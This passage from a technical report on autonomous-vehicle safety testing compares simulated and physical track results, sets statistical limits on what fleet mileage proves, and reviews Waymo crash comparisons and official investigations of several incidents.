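| Gen-NCAP | Reconstructed, with generated objects | Hazard on a path chosen by a language model |
| HUGSIM | Reconstructed | Varies by scenario, including aggressive drivers |
| AlpaSim competition | Reconstructed | Log replay |
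| *Driving in Corner Case* | Generated | Log replay, then one adversarial car |

### What the scenarios leave out

Most of these scenarios are short. A NeuroNCAP test begins four seconds before the collision would occur, and a Bench2Drive route takes 18 seconds at 30 km/h. Short scenarios make it easier to tell which hazard a model failed to handle, but they leave out problems that build up slowly, such as following too closely for several minutes. NeuroNCAP does give the planner some earlier images, for models that use past frames.

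Drivers and pedestrians also negotiate. At a narrow gap between parked cars, one driver may slow and wave to let the other go first. A pedestrian at the kerb may look at an approaching car, take half a step and wait to see whether it slows. None of the scenario types in NeuroNCAP, Bench2Drive or DriveE2E depends on a gesture or a glance. A replayed pedestrian steps out at the recorded moment whether or not the car has slowed. NeuroNCAP has no pedestrian hazards because its renderer can only move rigid objects, and a walking person changes shape.

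Reconstructed streets also tend to leave out people whom the recording car could not see. A pedestrian who stayed behind a parked van for the whole recording is missing from the simulation, even if the ego vehicle takes a different path and can see behind the van. DriveE2E's roadside cameras look down from above and capture most of these people. To measure their effect, Yu and colleagues removed all road users who had been hidden from the ego vehicle on the original drive. VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, which suggests that hidden road users make the test harder. However, TCP's score fell from 48.5 to 46.7, and all three changes are small, so the evidence is weak.

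An average over 800 ordinary intersection clips may not reveal this effect, since few of them probably include someone stepping out from behind a vehicle at the critical moment. Bench2Drive stages such an event, with a pedestrian emerging from between parked cars. In a street reconstructed from a car's own recording, slowing down beside a parked van in case someone is behind it can only lower a planner's progress score.

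## Physical trials on test tracks, and how far simulation agrees with them

Anyone who builds a simulator has to choose values for tyre grip, lidar noise and the time the car's computer takes to process each frame. On a closed test track, the real car and track surface determine these values. Track trials can therefore expose problems that nobody thought to simulate, and they are the most direct check on whether a simulated failure would also happen in reality. But they are slow, so most of what researchers know about the gap between simulation and reality rests on very few runs.

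### How a track trial works

In Euro NCAP's familiar pedestrian tests, a belt pulls a low platform carrying a soft, jointed dummy across the road. The dummy resembles a person to cameras and radar. A robot usually works the car's controls to hold an exact speed, and testers time the dummy so that a chosen part of the bumper will hit it unless the car brakes on its own. They repeat the test at higher speeds and score the car by whether it stops or how much it slows.

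The timing is harder with an autonomous vehicle, which chooses its own speed. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, had this problem when testing a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They wanted the dummy to start walking when the car came within a set distance, but the platform did not support that, and starting the dummy by eye was inaccurate. So they began a countdown when the car started moving and pressed the button to start the dummy when the time ran out. The dummy walked at 1 m/s, so if the car took a second longer than planned to reach the dummy's path, the dummy would be a metre further along.

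About eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and calibrating the equipment, and another half-day completing around 25 runs, which works out to roughly two and a half hours of labour per run.

On a test track, the lidar picks up real reflections, the brakes respond with their actual delay, and the driving software has to run in real time on the car's own computer. The other road user is still artificial, though. The dummy at GoMentum followed a straight line and paused for a preset time regardless of what the car did, like a replayed pedestrian in simulation.

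### Which parts are real

Several kinds of test lie between pure simulation and a track trial. In those called "in the loop", the part named before that phrase exchanges data with a simulation during the test, so each affects the other.

| Test | Vehicle's motion | Sensor data | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Simulated, but with some real parts, such as the control computer | Usually simulated | Simulated |
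| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added | Virtual, real or both |
| Track trial | Real | Real | Dummies and test vehicles |

The driving software under test is the same in every row. In their 2026 mapping of research on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not fully determine which parts of a test are real. For example, a vehicle-in-the-loop test may require the car to find the virtual traffic with its sensors, or it may simply give the car a list of positions, in which case perception is not tested.

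### Seven cases from 1,294 simulations

Fremont and colleagues studied whether simulation could identify the cases worth running on the track. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The cases differ in how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they stand still (1 to 3 seconds).

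The team built a detailed copy of the site in a simulator and ran 1,294 random cases with Apollo 3.5, the version of Baidu's software that Piazzoni and colleagues also tested. About 2% of the cases counted as unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The unsafe cases fell into two main clusters. The team chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe (F), three safe but close to unsafe (M) and two clearly safe (S). They aimed for the middle of each cluster so that small timing errors would be less likely to change the result.

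| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | **2.06**, **2.24**, 4.02, 6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | **1.58**, **2.24**, **2.44**, 3.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | **1.94**, 5.73, 6.36 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m |

Bold marks the unsafe runs. Simulation had predicted danger in 8 of the 23 runs, and 5 of those were unsafe (62.5%, exact 95% confidence interval 24% to 91%). It had predicted safety in the other 15, and 14 of those were safe (93.3%, interval 68% to 99.8%). Eight runs are too few to estimate precisely how often simulated danger is real.

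The predictions were still better than chance. Predictions no better than chance would have produced a split at least this favourable less than 1% of the time. But this figure and the intervals both treat the 23 runs as independent, when the runs came from only seven cases, two of them predicted unsafe, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The method clearly worked for choosing tests, since random selection would have spent nearly all the track time on crossings that were harmless in simulation. It is much less clear that a simulated pass means a car is safe. Of the track runs on cases that had passed in simulation, 1 in 15 failed. That rate is too high to apply to all such cases, because the team deliberately included cases near the boundary, and the one failure, in M3, was among them. If the rate did apply to all of them, they would produce about five-sixths of all real failures, because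 they make up 98% of all cases. The clearly safe cases had only five runs between them, all safe, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 52%.

### The spread between repeats

Repeats of the same case varied widely. In M2, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. In the M3 run that went wrong, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In 17 of the 23 runs, the car stayed further from the dummy than in simulation, so the simulator usually overestimated the danger.

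Some verdicts also depended on a few centimetres. One F2 run counted as unsafe at 2.44 metres but would have counted as safe with a threshold of 2.4. The same threshold also allows different clearances in different directions, because distance is measured from the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. At 2.5 metres, a pedestrian directly ahead is 40 centimetres from the bumper, while one beside the car is about a metre and a half from its side.

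To find out how much of the mismatch came from the dummy's timing, the team took four track runs with accurate position records and simulated each one five times, using the actual timings from the track. The real and simulated paths differed by an average of 0.9 to 1.4 metres along the route, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 metres between repeats of the same simulation. The team also measured the worst mismatch, counting a second of delay as equal to a metre of displacement. On this measure, real and simulated runs differed by 5 to 11, and repeated simulations by 1 to 4. A substantial gap therefore remained after the timing was corrected. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model the uphill slope accurately.

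The simulator is deterministic, so the repeated simulations should have been identical. The variation came from Apollo or from the link between Apollo and the simulator. A single simulated pass is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle would pass the same test again, even in simulation.

### What went wrong on the track

The only collision was in case F1. The car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still, and hit it. According to its records, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Long detection gaps like this one caused collisions in simulation.

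The other five unsafe runs had different causes. In four, the planner kept switching between letting the pedestrian pass and going first. In the fifth, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. As with the collisions that Xiong and colleagues analysed, most of the failures occurred after detection.

Fremont and colleagues describe these causes as hypotheses, and they diagnosed only the track failures. A case could have been unsafe in simulation for one reason and on the track for another, and comparing verdicts would still count it as a success for the simulator. Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019, so its failure rate is only of historical interest. Testing predictions case by case is still uncommon and worth copying.

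### The same course in four kinds of test

Fremont and colleagues compared simulation with track tests but could not separate the effects of the car's motion from those of its sensors. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated these effects using a small model car on a 4-metre-square indoor track. The car had a camera and a depth sensor with a 5-metre range, and a motion-capture system recorded its position to within a millimetre.

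They tested two driving systems. The modular one grouped nearby depth readings into obstacles and planned a path around them. The end-to-end one was a neural network trained on 50 laps of real driving in the same room. The harder of the two courses there had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the real car moved around the room, but the driving system received only sensor data simulated from the car's measured position. In the mixed-reality runs, the simulator rendered only the obstacles. Software overlaid them on the real camera image and, for the depth sensor, kept the closer of the real and virtual surfaces at each pixel.

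| Failed runs | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, with true obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – | – |
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

A developer who relied on simulation would have approved a modular system that failed half its real runs and rejected an end-to-end system that passed all of its real runs. Simulation also erred in the opposite direction for the end-to-end system, which passed every simulated run in the second room but failed every real one there.

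The second row of the table shows why the modular system failed. When the team bypassed the car's obstacle detection and gave the planner the true obstacle positions, the real car stopped failing. The real sensor had evidently reported obstacles late or inaccurately, while the simulated sensor had too little delay or error to cause the problem.

The simulated images were probably the problem for the end-to-end system, because its network had been trained on real images and the simulated ones looked quite different. On a standard similarity index, where 1 means identical, simulated images scored about 0.2 against real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.8 to 0.9.

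The simulated car's motion also had large errors. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% too far, and it turned left in too tight a circle. The five vehicle-in-the-loop runs used a real car, which removed these errors almost by definition, but the end-to-end system still failed all five. At least in this experiment, realistic motion helped little without realistic sensor data.

### How much weight eight runs can bear

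The difference between 4 failures in 8 real runs and 0 in 8 simulated runs is weaker evidence than it appears. The exact 95% interval is 16% to 84% for the real failure rate and 0% to 37% for the simulated one. If the two true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. The opposite case, with 5 failures in 5 runs against 0 in 5, is stronger evidence despite having fewer runs, because such a difference would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

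Matching counts of 4 in 8 also don't prove that mixed reality reproduces the real failure rate, because the intervals are so wide. The distances between the vehicle's paths are better evidence for Lambertenghi and colleagues' explanation. For the end-to-end system on the harder course, they measured a gap of 3.25 metres between the real and simulated paths, but only 0.30 metres between the real and mixed-reality paths. The modular system's real and simulated paths were 1.37 metres apart when it detected obstacles itself and 0.25 metres apart when it received their true positions.

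The bigger doubt is about scale, because the trials used a model car moving indoors at around 0.6 m/s past stationary objects. A car on the road has better sensors, more inertia and much less time to react. The simulator was also not fully photorealistic, and mixed reality became less accurate with distance. The outlines of two virtual obstacles overlapped well with real ones at 40 centimetres (0.75, where 1 is perfect) but poorly at 160 centimetres (0.29). The failure rates therefore can't be carried over to full-size vehicles.

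Some evidence suggests that the same kind of gap exists with full-size vehicles. In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues (2019) drove a prototype at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane while another car cut in from the left and braked. The prototype braked in response. When they recreated the event in simulation with the same driving software, the simulated car reacted about a second earlier and started to change lanes instead.

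The prototype's sensors placed the other car 1.4 metres too far away, but at that speed this error accounts for only 0.05 seconds of the difference. Most of the difference came from a delay in the sensors' estimates of the other car's speed and direction. Even a simulation based on the recorded sensor data lacked this delay, because the conversion software had recalculated the speeds to match the positions. This is one event with one car, but a one-second error is serious, since the pedestrian example allowed only 0.43 seconds of missed detection.

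According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Euro NCAP's virtual testing protocol requires developers to check their models against physical tests but allows idealised perception within its procedure. Idealised perception may be reasonable for checking when a car brakes once it has detected a hazard, but a test that assumed it would have passed the modular system that failed half its runs on the laboratory track.

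### Virtual traffic around a real car

A track trial with one dummy is manageable, but reproducing a busy junction would take dozens of robots. Testers can instead drive a real car on an empty track and surround it with virtual vehicles that respond to its movements.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan evaluated the safety of autonomous vehicles using virtual drivers trained by dense reinforcement learning. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learning how crashes happen gets almost no useful information from each hour of driving, because nearly every moment is uneventful. The dense version removes these moments from the training data and joins up the rest, in which a different manoeuvre could have led to a crash. The team reported that the method sped up safety evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

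If the virtual drivers were aggressive all the time, the crash rate would not reflect the rate on ordinary roads. An earlier paper by the same group, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), therefore kept traffic normal except for an occasional hostile manoeuvre at a well-chosen moment, and used importance weighting to correct the crash rate for these manoeuvres.

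Keeping the changes rare also keeps the weights from becoming extreme. If a program makes a single cut-in 100 times more likely than in real traffic, that run has a weight of 1/100. If it makes each of 1,000 actions just 1% more likely, the weights multiply to about 1/21,000, and a few unusual runs will dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* attributes the inefficiency of many earlier methods to this kind of variance, which limited them to short scenes with few road users.

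*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the idea at Mcity, the university's test site. A real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove several laps among virtual vehicles that reacted to it. The site's real traffic lights were linked to the simulation. The car crashed in various ways, consistent with the crashes in pure simulation. This is encouraging, but agreement on the kinds of crash is weaker evidence than agreement on how often they happen.

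### VP-AutoTest

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger platform of this type at Tongji University in Shanghai. It has 14 automated cars, mannequins, and driverless foam-bodied targets that can survive a crash. These share a test site with virtual traffic and with people in driving simulators, who can control a virtual or a real car.

The other vehicles can become more aggressive when the car under test copes well. In one merging test, a vehicle in the target lane accelerated, the car under test left it too little room, and the two collided side to side. With this adversarial behaviour switched on, the share of time-to-collision readings below 2.5 seconds rose from 2.6% to 5.8%.

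When a safety driver takes over, the platform can also copy the scene into the simulator and let the software continue driving there. In one left turn, the safety driver braked to let an oncoming car pass. In the simulation, the software turned first and the oncoming car slowed down. Cui and colleagues conclude that the takeover was unnecessary, but that depends on whether a real driver would have slowed as the simulated one did.

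A more serious limitation is that the cars receive the positions of virtual vehicles as data, so these tests could miss perception failures like those of the modular system in the small-car experiment.

To check the platform's realism, the team repeated five types of scenario, including lane changes and roundabouts, with real vehicles only. The vehicles' movements in the two versions correlated at 0.985 to 0.993. However, the analysis first shifted and stretched the recordings in time to line them up, which can remove the sort of delay that Wagner and colleagues found. The paths of two cars on the same road will also be highly correlated even if one brakes dangerously late.

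In another test, three real and three virtual vehicles were crossing a junction cooperatively when one real car slowed more gently than it had in simulation. The car interacting with it made an emergency stop in the middle of the junction. Comparing one car at a time could easily miss this effect of a small difference in braking on another vehicle.

### Combining both kinds of evidence

Simulation is cheap but biased, and real tests are accurate but few. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine them with a statistical technique called control variates. It requires pairs: some real drives, each with a simulation of the same drive. It also uses a larger number of simulations without a real counterpart. The estimate of average real performance is

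estimate = (1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) × Σ βG′ⱼ

F is the real result, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and G is the simulated result for the same drive. There are n such pairs. G′ is the result of each of the k extra simulations, and β sets how much influence the simulations have.

Suppose 100 real drives have an average closest distance of 10 metres and their simulated versions average 12, so the simulator overestimates the distance by about 2 metres. Another 1,000 simulations average 11.5 metres, which suggests that the 100 real drives happened to be slightly easier than usual. With β set to 1, the estimate is 10 − 12 + 11.5 = 9.5 metres. The simulator's 2-metre error cancels out because it affects both sets of simulations equally.

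The best value of β is

β = k/(k + n) × covariance(F, G) / variance(G)

and the variance of the estimate is then

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance(F)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With no correlation, the simulations contribute nothing. With a high correlation and many extra simulations, most of the uncertainty disappears.

Luo and colleagues tested this on 138 real drives through intersections and 781 extra simulations, all with the same driving software. The real drives alone gave an average closest distance of 10.6 metres, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 metres. Adding the simulations gave an estimate of 9.6 metres, with a margin of about 0.8 metres. The variance fell by 82.9%, close to the 85% that 781 simulations could achieve with perfect correlation. The team would have needed 807 real drives to match this precision without simulation.

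The correlation in that test was unusually high, at 0.995. The simulator had reconstructed each scene from the real drive, so the surrounding traffic probably determined most of the distance, whatever the software did. In another test, with a walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%.

Verdicts from dangerous scenarios are likely to fall somewhere in between. In Fremont and colleagues' 23 runs, the correlation between predicted and actual verdicts was about 0.61. If those runs had been a random sample, even unlimited simulation could have reduced the variance by only 37%. The modular system in the small-car experiment never failed in simulation, so its simulated verdicts did not vary and could not improve an estimate of its real failure rate.

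Luo and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter for safety. The method assumes that all drives are random samples of the conditions of interest, but developers tend to collect difficult drives. It also estimates averages, and one can learn little from a car's average distance from other vehicles about the rare moments when it gets too close.

### How seldom anyone compares the verdicts

Lambertenghi and colleagues screened 4,195 publications for a mapping study published in October 2026, and found 235 studies that measured the reality gap in vehicle testing or tried to reduce it. Of these, 179 (76%) tried to reduce it. The table shows what the 235 studies measured, and a study can appear in more than one row.

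| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception results | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |
| No metric | 23 |

Of the 34 studies with safety outcomes, 26 reported collision rates and only 8 reported how often the vehicle passed a test or needed a human to take over. Those 8 may not have compared simulated and physical verdicts case by case. Only three studies covered all of the first four rows, and covering them does not show whether an error in the sensor data changed the car's behaviour and then the verdict. The mapping did not record how many studies traced errors all the way from the sensor data to the verdict.

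Research has concentrated on whether simulated data look realistic, perhaps because anyone with a public dataset can check this. Ninety-one of the studies reported no physical equipment, and 76 used a full-size vehicle. But making an image more realistic may not change the test result, and a tiny delay that image-quality measures would not detect can reverse it.

The mapping calls for shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs, with counts of the cases in which both passed, both failed or only one failed. It also recommends reporting separately on cases near the boundary between passing and failing, where disagreement is most likely. The most dangerous disagreement is a simulated pass followed by a real failure, which happened in one of the six unsafe runs in Fremont and colleagues' trial (exact 95% interval for the share, 0.4% to 64%).

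To show with 95% confidence that simulation misses no more than 5% of real failures, a team would need to observe 59 failures on the track, all of which the simulation had predicted. At the failure rate in Fremont and colleagues' trial, that would take about 226 runs, or nine days' work for eight people, for one scenario and one version of the software.

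## What driving on public roads shows

On public roads, the vehicle, the weather and the other road users are real, and nobody stages the hazards. But serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to establish how often it has them. Investigators can learn from a single failure much sooner, if they find out what the vehicle detected and why it acted as it did.

### What a clean record proves

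Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/n per mile. If a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a fatal crash, that is only enough to conclude that its rate is below 30 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

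Human drivers do much better than that. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. A fleet would need to drive 224 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to 1.34, and 273 million to bring it down to 1.1.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate is 4.74/n instead of 3/n, so Waymo's mileage cannot yet support a bound below 1.75 per 100 million miles. At the 2022 rate, one would expect between three and four deaths over the same distance, so this bound doesn't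 mean that the cars are dangerous, but the counts are too small to distinguish a good fleet from an average one.

Proving a modest improvement would take far longer. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the difference would become statistically clear only after about 43 deaths and 4 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 4 billion miles would take about 20 years.

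The national rate is also only roughly comparable with a fleet's record. It covers rural roads and motorways as well as city streets, and it counts each death once, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it.

The assumption of a constant rate is harder to defend, because any software update can change it. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. One software release was in wide use for about nine weeks that autumn, or about 18 million miles. Even if no deaths occurred over that distance, this would show only that the release caused fewer than 17 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 12 times the human rate. Much of the software presumably carries over from one release to the next, so older miles still provide some evidence, but the 3/n rule gives no way to calculate how much.

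### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates much sooner. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the study's main results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) adds that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website.

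*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results of another study, which counts liability insurance claims instead of police reports. The most independent comparison is in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

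| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusted | 85% for serious injuries, 92% for pedestrian crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims against drivers from the same areas | 88% for property damage, 92% for injuries |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same cities | 68% for all crashes, 81% for injury crashes |
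| Waymo's website | 271.3 million | As in Kusano and colleagues | 82% for injury crashes, 95% for serious injuries |

All four cover Waymo and many of the same miles, so they are not independent confirmations. They do show that the advantage holds under different ways of counting.

Until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, but human drivers often don't report them, so IIHS had to decide which crashes to count. Its researchers reviewed 736 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a human driver would probably have reported 22% of them to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Of the crashes in that 22%, 64 involved a Waymo car without a human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 crashes per million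 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%. The researchers' judgement of the reports adds some uncertainty. But Waymo had 64 such crashes and would have had 203 at the human rate, so the researchers would have to have misjudged a great many reports to reverse the result.

Waymo's own figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries, compared with about 58 for the human benchmark. Even 8.8 crashes, the upper end of the 95% interval for Waymo's count, would be 85% fewer than the benchmark. However, Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so the total may leave out some recent crashes.

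The breakdown by crash type is more relevant to accident-prone scenarios. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections instead of an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published counts don't show which car was in front. If it was usually the Waymo, some of these crashes may have happened because it braked early. Rear-end collisions also increased in simulation after Hiratsuka and colleagues added an emergency brake.

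### Objections to the comparisons

The result depends on which roads the human drivers used. Waymo leaves out freeways and adjusts the human benchmark to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjusted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet that moved from one city to the other could appear safer or less safe without driving any differently.

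The studies differ most clearly in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods and outcomes, but a single percentage for the whole fleet hides this difference. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but from too little driving to mean much.

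Correcting for unreported crashes only modestly increases Waymo's estimated safety advantage over human drivers. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, where its advantage is at least as large.

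The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The insurance study partly addresses this with a second baseline of recent cars with modern driver assistance. The reductions against it were almost the same, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. None of the four comparisons uses attentive, sober drivers as the baseline, but Waymo makes that comparison in simulation with its NIEON reference driver.

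The most serious objection to using these data to judge the current version's safety is that the software has changed. The 271.3 million miles combine years of releases, and the IIHS data end in 2024. A new defect that seldom causes an injury can leave a fleet's average almost unchanged, as several recent defects did.

### What officials have established

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable cause, while NHTSA can investigate defects and oversees recalls. The manufacturer writes the recall report that NHTSA publishes, so the report's explanation of a defect is the company's own.

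| Case | Official findings | Questions for investigators | Company statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Probable cause | – | – |
| Santa Monica, January 2026 | Preliminary facts | Was the car cautious enough near a school? | Speed at impact, comparison with a human driver |
| Flooded roads, 2026 | – | – | What the car detected and how it responded |
| Avride, 2025–26 | Preliminary review of crash videos | Can the system change lanes and avoid obstacles safely? | Cause and remedy |
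| School buses, 2025–26 | Preliminary facts of one incident; most incidents followed the fix | Why did violations continue? | Cause and remedy |

The Uber crash is the only one of the five with a final official explanation. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 70 km/h, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 26 metres.

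Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

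A frame-by-frame detection score could have penalised the wrong labels, but it would not have shown that changing the label erased a pedestrian's tracking history. Piazzoni and colleagues tested directly for this kind of failure with a simulated jaywalker, whose identity the tracker kept losing.

### A child between queued cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, ran between that car and the SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo's path. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25-mph school zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries.

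The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed. Waymo says its car hit the child at under 6 mph, as Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reports. Waymo also says that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If both figures are right, the car's advantage came from a small difference in timing. At a deceleration of 7.6 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.3 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres, so the model driver would have started braking 2.1 metres, or about 0.3 seconds, later than the car. The earlier braking still matters because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

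The comparison starts when the child appears, however, and takes the car's speed as given. At 15 mph, the same braking from the same point would have stopped the car about 40 centimetres short of her. A 15-mph zone had ended only 12 metres before the crash site. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) accordingly asks whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. (It describes the child as running from behind a double-parked SUV, as Waymo does, whereas the NTSB's account of a queue comes from video.)

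The car would probably have passed a detection benchmark, since nothing published so far suggests that it detected the girl late. By Waymo's account, it would also have passed a test against a reference driver. The benchmarks lack a test that begins several seconds before the child appears and scores the approach speed. The open-loop test with hidden pedestrians, described earlier, starts its critical phase half a second before they emerge, and a car at 17 mph travels less than 4 metres in that time. A closed-loop benchmark that rewards progress may even give the faster approach a higher score.

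### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove onto a flooded road. The water carried it into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water on a road with a 40-mph limit, slowed and kept going.

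If so, this failure resembles one that Xiong and colleagues found in end-to-end models, which often hit objects they had detected, although here there was no collision. Corruption benchmarks wouldn't reveal it, because their rain degrades the sensor data but leaves the road passable. Software that marks unfamiliar areas of an image might have flagged the water, but the car already had a warning. Its software had to determine whether the water was too deep, and stop the car if it couldn't tell. A simulator can test this only if it models what water does to a car, and the simple vehicle model in NeuroNCAP omits even friction.

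Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This makes the cars less likely to meet floodwater but doesn't correct how they respond to it, and it works only if someone predicts the flood. In May, Waymo paused its service in six cities after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026).

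Stopping also has drawbacks. Several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when streets in San Francisco flooded in November, according to a local blog cited in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A useful test would need to include shallow puddles that a car should drive through, just as Goldshmidt and colleagues' paired Euro NCAP scenarios penalise needless braking.

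A recall over freeway construction zones was less clearly caused by a planning failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says a car might enter such a zone at speed because it prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Chen's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026) reports that Waymo issued another recall in November after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, and that California had by then banned it from the state's freeways. Waymo's published crash comparison excludes freeways, so none of this affects it.

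### Avride's ordinary obstacles

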